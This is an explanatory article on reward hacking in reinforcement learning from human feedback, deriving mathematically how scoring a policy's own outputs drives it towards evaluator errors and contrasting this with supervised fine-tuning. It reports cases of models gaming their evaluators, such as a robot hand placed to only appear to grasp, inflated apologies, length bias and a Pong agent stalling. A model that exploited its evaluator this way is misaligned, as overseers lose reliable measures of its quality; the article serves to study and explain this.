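# How feedback on a model's own outputs creates optimisation pressure against the evaluator

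## Policies, evaluators and two ways of training

After a language model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers train it further in two broadly different ways. They can collect finished answers and train the model to give them a higher probability, or they can have the model write its own answers, score them, and train it to write more like the ones that scored well.

The second way, training a model on scores for its own answers, pushes the model towards the scorer's mistakes as well as towards good answers, even though nobody set out to attack the scorer. No scoring method is perfect, so some poor answers get better scores than they deserve. The model will sometimes write such an answer, and the inflated score makes it more likely to write that kind of answer again. A model that only imitates a fixed set of answers has no comparable way of finding the scorer's mistakes,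 though it can inherit mistakes made when someone selected those answers.

In one harmless case, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1 in late 2025, and later models used it even more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles users could choose. Staff compared answers to the same problem with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward tended to favour the answers with those words, which nobody had intended. The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explains part of the pattern, but "goblin" also became more common in answers written without those instructions.

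*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a more damaging case, in which a scoring model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The model in training apologised more and more persistently, and the training run eventually collapsed.

### Policy, evaluator and evaluator error

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$:

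$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. A model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt is called a *policy*. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, each action is the next token.

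The *evaluator* is whatever scores outputs during training. Its score is the *proxy reward*, $\hat r(x,y)$, and the quality that developers want the score to measure is the *true reward*, $r^*(x,y)$. The difference between them is the *evaluator error*:

$$e(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$$

A positive error means the output is overrated. Suppose an apologetic non-answer deserves a 1 but gets a 4, while a plain, helpful answer deserves a 3 and gets a 3. The evaluator has scored the helpful answer correctly but still ranks it below the non-answer.

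An *exploit* is an output, or a kind of output, whose proxy reward is high because of evaluator error. Much of the literature uses the term "reward hacking", which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, defines as optimisation towards responses with high predicted reward but without correspondingly high true utility. Some writers, including Leike, Krueger and colleagues in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), also count "reward tampering", where a system interferes with the code or hardware that computes its reward. Exploits in the sense used here need no tampering, since the evaluator runs as built but returns the wrong reward.

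In most cases of interest, such as medical advice, true reward can't be measured directly the way an Atari score can. Experimenters therefore often treat the scores of a large model, the *gold reward model*, as the true reward, and train smaller proxy models on its judgments. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for instance, uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Using a gold model lets experimenters measure *overoptimisation*, in which proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls.

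Overoptimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook, distinguishes the two. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised model gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but a higher proxy reward no longer means that it is doing better at the goal. The popular form of Goodhart's law expresses the same idea, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

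### Who or what does the scoring

Developers commonly use four kinds of evaluator. A *reward model* is a trained network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. A *verifier* applies a mechanical check, such as running a program against unit tests or comparing a final answer with an answer key. Developers can also use a second language model as a judge, usually with written criteria, or have people rate the outputs.

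Evaluators can be wrong in different ways. A test suite is exact on the inputs it tests but gives no information about any others, so a function that returns correct values for the tested inputs and nonsense for the rest gets full marks. A judge model can favour qualities that are not in its written criteria.

Policies can exploit human raters too. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. There may be no such easy fix for text. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which raters with unlimited time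 still missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

People are also slow and expensive, and reinforcement learning needs a great many scores, which is the main reason for using reward models. Human raters judge a sample of outputs, and a network learns to imitate their judgments and then scores everything else. The whole arrangement is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model's errors therefore come from two sources, the raters' own mistakes and the network's failures to predict what the raters would have said.

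### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Raters find it easier to say which of two outputs is better than to give consistent marks out of ten. Most reward models therefore learn from pairs. The standard recipe, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied to deep neural networks, assumes that each output has a hidden score and that raters choose between outputs with probabilities that depend on those scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952:

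$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp \hat r(x,y_1)}{\exp \hat r(x,y_1) + \exp \hat r(x,y_2)}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Dividing top and bottom by the numerator shows that only the difference between the two scores matters. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when $y_1$ scores 1 point higher, and about 95% when it scores 3 points higher. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

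To fit the model, developers adjust the network until it assigns high probability to the choices the raters actually made. For a winning output $y_w$ and a losing output $y_l$, the quantity to minimise is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a score gap into a probability.

Raters make careless mistakes even when one output is obviously better, but the plain formula gives such mistakes almost no probability. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

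The loss is computed only on pairs that raters compared, so the network has to extrapolate its scores for all other outputs. The loss also rewards the use of any feature that helps predict the raters' choices, whether or not the raters cared about it. For example, if the better answers in the data also tend to be longer, the network may learn to give longer answers higher scores.

This seems to be common. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that most of the improvement in reward during RLHF came from longer outputs in three settings. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they reproduced most of RLHF's gains over supervised fine-tuning. They identify reward models as the dominant source of the bias towards length, and trace it back to the preference data.

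A reward model could learn to favour apologies in the same way, if raters often preferred polite refusals to harmful answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) labels a number of "I'm sorry, I cannot" responses as reward hacking, along with others that are too long. But excessive apologising does not by itself prove that a model is exploiting its evaluator. Some chat models in 2023 refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process, and Lambert argues that blaming the training method for this would be inaccurate, because the developers' data guidelines had set the balance between caution and usefulness.

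### The two objectives side by side

*Supervised fine-tuning* starts from a fixed dataset $D$ of prompts and outputs, whose content does not depend on the model in training. It looks for the parameters that maximise the average log-probability of those outputs:

$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Reinforcement learning starts from a set of prompts, $D_x$, and an evaluator. It looks for the parameters that maximise the average score of outputs drawn from the policy:

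$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_x,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over whatever is specified in its subscript. In the first formula, the outputs $y$ come from $D$ and stay the same when $\theta$ changes. The policy appears only inside the brackets, where it gives each output a probability. In the second formula, the policy is in the subscript because it generates the outputs, and the score inside the brackets does not contain $\theta$. Changing $\theta$ therefore affects the second objective only by changing which outputs are scored.

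A supervised training step takes some examples from the dataset and adjusts the parameters to make them more probable. Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning in their dialogue experiments. For each step, they drew 64 prompts, had the policy write eight answers to each, and had a reward model score all 512. In one version of the method, they then compared each score with the average score of the other seven answers to the same prompt. The update made answers above that average more probable and answers below it less probable. The updated policy then wrote new answers for the next step.

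Scores of this kind, given to outputs sampled from the current policy, are *on-policy feedback*. In practice, the outputs may come from a slightly earlier version of the policy. Huang and colleagues made two passes over each batch before replacing it, and by the second pass the policy had already changed a little. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, mainly into learning from externally supplied outputs and learning from outputs that the model generated itself. They treat the type of feedback as secondary.

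### KL divergence, the KL penalty and best-of-n

It helps to have a measure of how far training has moved a policy from its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual choice is the *KL divergence*. For a given prompt it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If 1% of the original policy's outputs are of a certain kind, and the trained policy writes only outputs of that kind in the same relative proportions, the divergence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats. So a few nats can mean a large change in behaviour.

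The *KL penalty* puts this measure into the objective. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used it to keep the policy from moving too far from the language model it started as, and it became a standard part of RLHF:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_x,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

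The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each nat of divergence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies this penalty on the grounds that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty is imprecise, because it subtracts the same amount per nat whether the policy moves towards better answers or towards exploits.

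*Best-of-n* leaves the parameters alone. The policy writes $n$ outputs, the evaluator scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats it as the main alternative to reinforcement learning for optimising a reward model's score. Although nothing in the model changes, keeping only the winners amounts to using a different policy, and one can ask how far that policy is from the original. The common answer is

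$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula comes from ranking every possible output by its score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random output is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. The rank $u$ of the best of $n$ outputs has density $nu^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1, and the formula is the KL divergence between these two distributions. It gives about 0.6 nats for $n = 4$, 1.8 for $n = 16$ and 4.5 for $n = 256$, so each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

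The formula assumes that ties and repeated outputs are extremely rare. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a counterexample in which the original policy has only two outputs, both equally likely. The true divergence then never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.7 nats, however large $n$ becomes, because once the better output is nearly certain to win, further samples change almost nothing.

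### Where the worry came from

Concern about exploits is about as old as training deep networks on human comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had people compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The reward model kept learning from new clips while the policy trained. The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered, and in one variant they gathered all the comparisons at the beginning.

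That variant did badly. In Pong, it sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally went on endlessly. The researchers attributed this to the policy's behaviour changing as it trains, which means a reward model that has seen only early behaviour captures just part of the true reward. They concluded that human feedback has to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

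A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reported persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. Leike and colleagues then proposed reward modelling as a general way to make AI systems do what their users intend, and listed reward hacking among its main obstacles. They thought a better reward model could in principle remove any particular exploit. They left open whether this would work in practice, and called that question possibly the greatest weakness of their proposal.

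## How scoring a policy's own outputs selects for the evaluator's errors

The pull towards exploits follows from the reinforcement learning objective itself. The formulas below deal with one prompt at a time, so they leave out $x$. They split the proxy reward into true reward and evaluator error:

$$\hat r(y) = r^*(y) + e(y)$$

### What a single update reinforces

The policy's average score is $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\hat r(y)$. Training moves the parameters in the direction that raises $J$ fastest, which is the gradient. The scores don't depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities need differentiating, and the chain rule gives $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$. Therefore

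$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

This is the *policy gradient*. The vector $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ points in the direction that makes the output $y$ more probable. A training algorithm samples some outputs, multiplies each output's vector by its score, and averages the results. Writing the score as true reward plus error gives

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r^*(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

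The two terms have the same form, so a point of error moves the parameters as far as a point of quality. The apologetic non-answer from the previous section deserved a 1 but got a 4, and it receives the same update as if it had deserved the 4. The algorithm uses only the sum, so it can't reinforce quality separately from error.

Probabilities must add up to 1, so training can only make some outputs more likely by making others less likely. As a result, the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over the policy's own outputs is zero, so subtracting the same number from every score leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Developers usually subtract the average score.

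The effect is easiest to see in a policy with one adjustable number $z_y$ for each output and probabilities proportional to $\exp z_y$. For such a policy,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y} = \pi_\theta(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - J(\theta)\big)$$

Training strongly increases an output's probability if the output scores well above the current average and the policy already produces it often. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more general case in which outputs share features, so raising the probability of one output also tends to raise the probability of similar outputs.

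### What many updates add up to

One gradient step shows the direction of training but not where it leads. For that, it helps to look at the *tilted policy*, which multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score:

$$\pi_\eta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(\eta\,\hat r(y))}{Z(\eta)}$$

The number $\eta$ measures how strongly the policy optimises the score, and $Z(\eta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At $\eta = 0$, the distribution is the base policy.

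The tilted policy is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective from the previous section, with $\eta = 1/\beta$. The objective equals $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\eta)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi_\eta$. Real training only approximates this optimum. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that sampling exactly from the tilted policy would require a sum over every possible continuation of a text.

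The average of any quantity $f(y)$ under the tilted policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[f] = \frac{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta \hat r(y)} f(y)}{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta \hat r(y)}}$$

Differentiating with the quotient rule gives $\mathbb{E}_\eta[f\,\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_\eta[f]\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[\hat r]$, which is the covariance of $f$ and the proxy reward. Putting in the proxy reward, the error and the true reward for $f$ gives three rates of change:

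$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\mathbb{E}_\eta[\hat r] = \mathrm{Var}_\eta(\hat r)$$

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\mathbb{E}_\eta[e] = \mathrm{Cov}_\eta(e, \hat r)$$

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\mathbb{E}_\eta[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_\eta(r^*, \hat r) = \mathrm{Var}_\eta(r^*) + \mathrm{Cov}_\eta(r^*, e)$$

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, derives the same kind of identity for a distribution tilted by a learned score. The average proxy reward can't fall as $\eta$ rises, because its rate of change is a variance, which is never negative. Average error grows whenever outputs with larger errors tend to score higher, which is normally the case because the error is part of the score.

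The last line also shows that true reward falls only when the covariance of true reward and error is negative and larger in size than the variance of true reward. This means the evaluator must tend to overrate worse outputs, strongly enough to outweigh the real differences in quality among the policy's outputs.

### An example with three outputs

Suppose a policy can write only three outputs. A is mediocre, B is good, and C is an exploit that the policy almost never writes at first.

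| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.899 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The evaluator is exactly right 99.9% of the time, and its mean error on the base policy's outputs is only 0.003. To find the tilted policy at $\eta = 2$, multiply each base probability by $e^{2\hat r}$. That gives 2.444 for A, 0.739 for B and 0.403 for C. Dividing by their sum, 3.586, turns these weights into probabilities of 68.1%, 20.6% and 11.2%. The same calculation for other values of $\eta$ gives:

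| $\eta$ | Share of B | Share of C | Mean true reward | Mean proxy reward | Mean error | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.550 | 0.553 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 1 | 15.3% | 1.1% | 0.571 | 0.605 | 0.034 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 20.6% | 11.2% | 0.547 | 0.884 | 0.337 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 3.1% | 93.1% | 0.050 | 2.843 | 2.792 | 6.21 |

Optimisation helps at first, because B gains probability from A while C is still too rare to matter. Mean true reward peaks at about 0.574 when $\eta$ is about 1.35 and C makes up less than 3% of the outputs. It then falls, and by $\eta = 4$ the policy produces almost nothing but C. The proxy reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady progress.

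The covariance formula explains the sudden change. At $\eta = 0$, mean error grows at a rate of 0.007 per unit of $\eta$, while mean true reward grows at 0.021. At $\eta = 2$, mean error grows at 0.714, about a hundred times as fast, and mean true reward falls at 0.107. The rates change because C has become common enough to contribute to the covariance, while the evaluator stays the same.

The curve has a different shape in other examples. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes: true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through a case of immediate decline, in which the evaluator overrates an output that the base policy already writes half the time. With more kinds of output, the curve can turn more than once, since each output that becomes the most common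 can be better or worse than the one before.

### Accuracy on old outputs

Developers usually test a reward model on outputs from the base policy or a mixture of earlier policies. In the example, such a test would make the evaluator look excellent, because a sample of 100 base outputs has a 90% chance of not containing C.

What matters for training is a different average. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show that the gap between the proxy objective and the true one equals the mean error on the trained policy's own outputs. They then bound that gap using the error on the outputs that the reward model learned from:

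$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{2}\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[e(y)^2\big]}$$

The first square root is a coverage factor, which equals 1 if the policy hasn't changed and grows as the policy moves towards outputs that used to be rare. The second is the typical size of the error on old outputs.

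In the three-output example, with the base policy as the old one, the typical error is about 0.095 and doesn't change with $\eta$. The coverage factor rises from 1 at $\eta = 0$ to about 29 at $\eta = 4$. Their product at $\eta = 4$ is 2.79, almost exactly the policy's mean error, so the bound is nearly tight here. A reward model can therefore have a root-mean-square error below 0.1 on its training data and a mean error of nearly 3 on the outputs it leads a policy to write.

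A better reward model helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. If C were ten times rarer in the base policy, the mean error on old outputs would be ten times smaller, but C would still overtake B at $\eta \approx 3.5$ instead of $\eta \approx 2.3$. The delay is this short because tilting raises C's probability relative to B's exponentially in $\eta$, while the improvement only divides C's initial probability by ten.

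Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough expected error in the learned reward on test data guarantees low worst-case regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one available. But for any fixed level of error above zero, some realistic data distributions still allow a policy that does well on the learned reward to have high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

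Optimisation changes which of the evaluator's mistakes matter most. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the accuracy of a reward model under KL-penalised training as an exponentially weighted prediction problem. At $\eta = 4$, an error on an output that scores 3 counts about 22,000 times as much as an equally large error on an equally common output that scores 0.5, whereas ordinary test accuracy weights the two errors equally.

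Keeping the policy close to its base limits how much the mean error can rise. Wahi gives a bound of $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ on the change in mean error when all errors lie within a range of width $M$. In the example, $M$ is 3. At $\eta = 1$ the bound is 0.38, while the actual increase is 0.03. At $\eta = 4$ the bound is 5.3, which is uninformative because no error exceeds 3.

Distance is also a poor way to tell which of two policies exploits the proxy more. Wahi constructs one policy that moves 0.28 nats away from an overrated output and another that moves 0.013 nats towards it. The second has the larger gap between proxy and true reward.

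### Noise without bias

The exploit in the example was a single huge mistake. Overrating doesn't require one. It appears even when every score is right on average.

Suppose every output is worth 0 and the evaluator's scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so no output is systematically overrated. If we keep only the highest-scoring output, its score averages 1.54 when chosen from 10 outputs, 2.51 from 100 and 3.24 from 1,000. The output we keep is still worth 0, so its whole score is error.

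Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They studied it in business decisions where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The effect is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Khalaf and colleagues apply that idea to best-of-n sampling.

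*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that, when scores are unbiased, the error of the top-scoring option (its score minus its true value) averages zero or more. The top-scoring option scores at least as high as the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so its error is at least as large. The truly best option's error averages zero, because the scores are unbiased and nobody picked that option for its score.

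The effect is smaller when the options really differ, because noise then changes the winner less often. With three options of equal value, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise on average. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, it is too high by 0.54. The original article gave 0.22 for that case, but Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction traced the number to a mistake in their simulation. The corrected figures shrink much more slowly as the options move apart.

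The effect of noise also depends on whether it is repeatable. A frozen reward model gives the same output the same score every time, so an undeserved high score reinforces that output whenever the policy writes it. A human rater who is careless at random will overrate an output on one occasion and underrate it on another. This random noise makes individual updates less accurate, but it cancels out of the expected policy gradient. If best-of-n scores each candidate only once, the noise can't average out before it picks the winner.

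### How selection divides between quality and noise

In practice outputs do differ in quality, so a high score is partly deserved. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a formula for how large that part is. Suppose true reward and error are independent and both follow normal distributions. Among outputs that receive a score $s$, the average true reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid \hat r = s] = \mathbb{E}[r^*] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}[e]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

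The bracketed term is how far the score lies above average. The fraction is the share of that distance that reflects real quality, and it depends only on the variances of quality and error. If quality and error vary equally, the share is one half. For example, if both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an average score of about 3.55 and an average quality of about 1.77. If the error's standard deviation is half that of quality, the share rises to 80%.

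Because the share is positive whenever quality varies, a higher score still means a better output on average. The developer gets less true reward than the score indicates, and the shortfall grows with the strength of selection, but true reward doesn't fall. The same is true of the tilted policy if true reward and error are independent under the base policy. Tilting by their sum is then the same as tilting by each one separately, which leaves them independent. Their covariance therefore stays at zero, and true reward rises at a rate equal to its own variance.

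Independent noise of this kind therefore can't explain the falls in true reward that experiments have measured. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* suggests that the main cause is reward models failing on outputs unlike those they were trained on. For instance, a reward model that has learned to favour length keeps giving longer answers higher scores well after extra words stop helping. The error in the three-output example also depends heavily on quality, since it affects only the worst output.

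Even if an evaluator's errors are independent of true reward, selecting for high scores can fail to improve quality when those errors can be extreme. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if very large values, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a developer who keeps only outputs that score above a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true reward, raising the threshold eventually brings average true reward back to its level in the base policy, because extremely high scores nearly always result from extreme errors and give almost no information about quality. If the error's tail is light enough and true reward has no upper limit, raising the threshold can instead increase average true reward without limit.

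Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two openly available reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, which is mildly reassuring. But they think the independence assumption probably fails in practice, and the three-output example shows how much can go wrong without it, even when no error is larger than 3.

### When training exploits an error

Scoring a policy's own outputs selects for an evaluator's error only if the evaluator overrates an output, the policy can produce that output, and the score feeds back into what the policy writes.

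**The error is positive.** A positive error does no harm, however, if it is the same for every output to a prompt. Suppose an evaluator adds 10 to every score, so its mean error is 10. Subtracting a constant from every score leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. In the tilted policy, the factor $e^{10\eta}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, and best-of-n picks the same winner. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because the policy only chooses among outputs to the same prompt. Reward models fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula already have an arbitrary constant of this kind.

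So the error has to be higher than the errors on competing outputs. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) makes this exact by comparing a policy tilted by the true reward with one tilted by the proxy. The KL divergence between them is a weighted sum of the variance of the error along a path of policies from one to the other. If the error is constant, its variance is zero and the two policies are identical.

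A growing gap between proxy and true reward is evidence of exploitation only if both are on the same scale. An evaluator that doubles every true reward ranks all outputs correctly, and training against it is like training on the true reward with twice the $\eta$. The mean error still rises during training, because it equals the mean true reward.

Some positive errors are also harmless. In the three-output example, the policy starts with a mean score of 0.553. If the evaluator gave a worthless output 0.3 instead of 0, the output would still score below average, and training would generally still make it rarer. Shang and colleagues call such errors benign. They also prove that some negative errors help. A policy can get stuck for an arbitrarily long time on mediocre outputs that it already writes often, and an evaluator that underrates those outputs can push it towards better ones.

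**The policy can reach the output.** As Wahi notes, a language model in principle gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so the practical question is whether training will sample a given exploit. Best-of-n can only select from the outputs the policy writes. In the example, a sample of 16 outputs contains C 1.6% of the time, and the highest-scoring of the 16 has a mean true reward of 0.89. This mean falls to 0.77 with 256 samples and to 0.37 with 1,000 samples, which contain C 63% of the time.

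Gradient training has a similar weakness with rare outputs because it pushes each output in proportion to its current probability. At the start of the example, B scores much lower than C but gets a push about 18 times as strong. If the policy has one adjustable number per output and follows the exact gradient, mean true reward passes 0.95 while C's probability is still about 0.1%. C eventually dominates if training continues long enough. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs make almost no difference within a fixed training time, though how improbable they must be depends exponentially on that time.

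Their guarantee covers a simplified policy with a single prompt, and it is hard to know how much protection it offers in a large network, where an exploit may share features with good outputs. If B and C were both long and confident, every update in favour of B could also make C more likely, even before the policy had written C.

If developers only record the scores, an evaluator error makes a measurement wrong but doesn't affect the policy's outputs. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n answers, which favours overrated outputs, but the effect doesn't build up from one prompt to the next. In reinforcement learning it does build up, because training uses the scores to update the policy.

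This makes exploits easier to find as training proceeds. Huang and colleagues scored 512 outputs at each step. In batches of that size, C appears about once in every two batches when it makes up 0.1% of the policy's outputs, about six times per batch at 1.1%, and about 57 times per batch at 11.2%. Each time C appears, it receives another high score, which makes it more likely to appear again. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the general process "optimization amplification" in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

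## Why a fixed dataset cannot be searched for errors in the same way

Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset has no feedback loop like the one that makes exploits more common in reinforcement learning. The argument runs in four steps:

1. The examples don't depend on the model's parameters.
2. The training loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the distribution of the data.
3. A wrong example therefore affects the model in proportion to its share of the data, and longer training doesn't raise that share.
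4. So the model has no way to discover an error that is absent from the data.

That the examples don't depend on the parameters is simply what makes a dataset fixed. That the loss is lowest at a match takes one line of algebra. If $p(y)$ is the share of output $y$ in the data, the average loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log \pi_\theta(y) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

where $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$ is the entropy of the data. Training can't change $H(p)$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi_\theta = p$.

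The claim about shares is easiest to check in a policy with one adjustable number $z_y$ per output, as in the previous section. Supervised fine-tuning pushes that number by

$$\frac{\partial J_{\text{SFT}}}{\partial z_y} = p(y) - \pi_\theta(y)$$

This push weakens as the model's probability of producing an output approaches that output's frequency in the data, and it reverses if the probability rises above that frequency. By contrast, the reinforcement learning push on the exploit C gets about a hundred times stronger as C grows from 0.1% to 11.2% of the policy's outputs.

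The score $\hat r$ doesn't appear in the supervised formula, so supervised fine-tuning would be the same if the evaluator gave C a score of 3,000 instead of 3. A fine-tuned model may still write an exploit by accident, because a network gives some probability to outputs that aren't in its training data. But supervised fine-tuning doesn't score that output, so writing the exploit once doesn't make it more likely next time.

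### The three-output example with a fixed dataset

Suppose the dataset, like the base policy, is 89.9% A, 10% B and 0.1% C. A model that fits it perfectly writes C 0.1% of the time. Its mean true reward is 0.550 and its mean evaluator error is 0.003, however long training continues. The policy tilted towards the proxy reward with $\eta = 4$ writes C 93.1% of the time.

Without scores, the fine-tuned model also never writes the good output B more than 10% of the time. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes this trade-off when it compares an imitator with an agent that learns from rewards. We should expect the imitator "to mostly only act in the way the mentor would", which is good for safety, but the agent that learns from rewards could do much better than some mentors.

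A real dataset is a finite sample, so the share of C in it is partly luck. Among datasets of 1,000 examples drawn from these proportions, about 37% contain no C, 37% contain one, and 26% contain two or more. A developer may therefore, by chance, train on two or three times the expected share of exploits. But neither this chance variation nor the training depends on the evaluator's scores, and the average share over many datasets is still 0.1%.

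Most datasets also have only one answer per prompt, and a large network can memorise them. If one of 1,000 prompts is wrongly answered with a C, enough training will raise the probability of C on that prompt from near zero to near one, but the model will still write C only once across the 1,000 prompts. Its answers to new prompts depend on how it generalises, and an error that follows a simple pattern may spread further than an isolated one.

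### Why a held-out set is a sound check

Developers detect memorisation by testing the model on examples they kept out of training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data in this way the "one simple trick" on which machine learning turns. It works, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, because the trained model is independent of the held-out set. For a loss between 0 and 1 and $n$ held-out examples, the measured average lies within

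$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true average with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence, that is 1.9 percentage points. The number of parameters and the length of training don't enter the formula.

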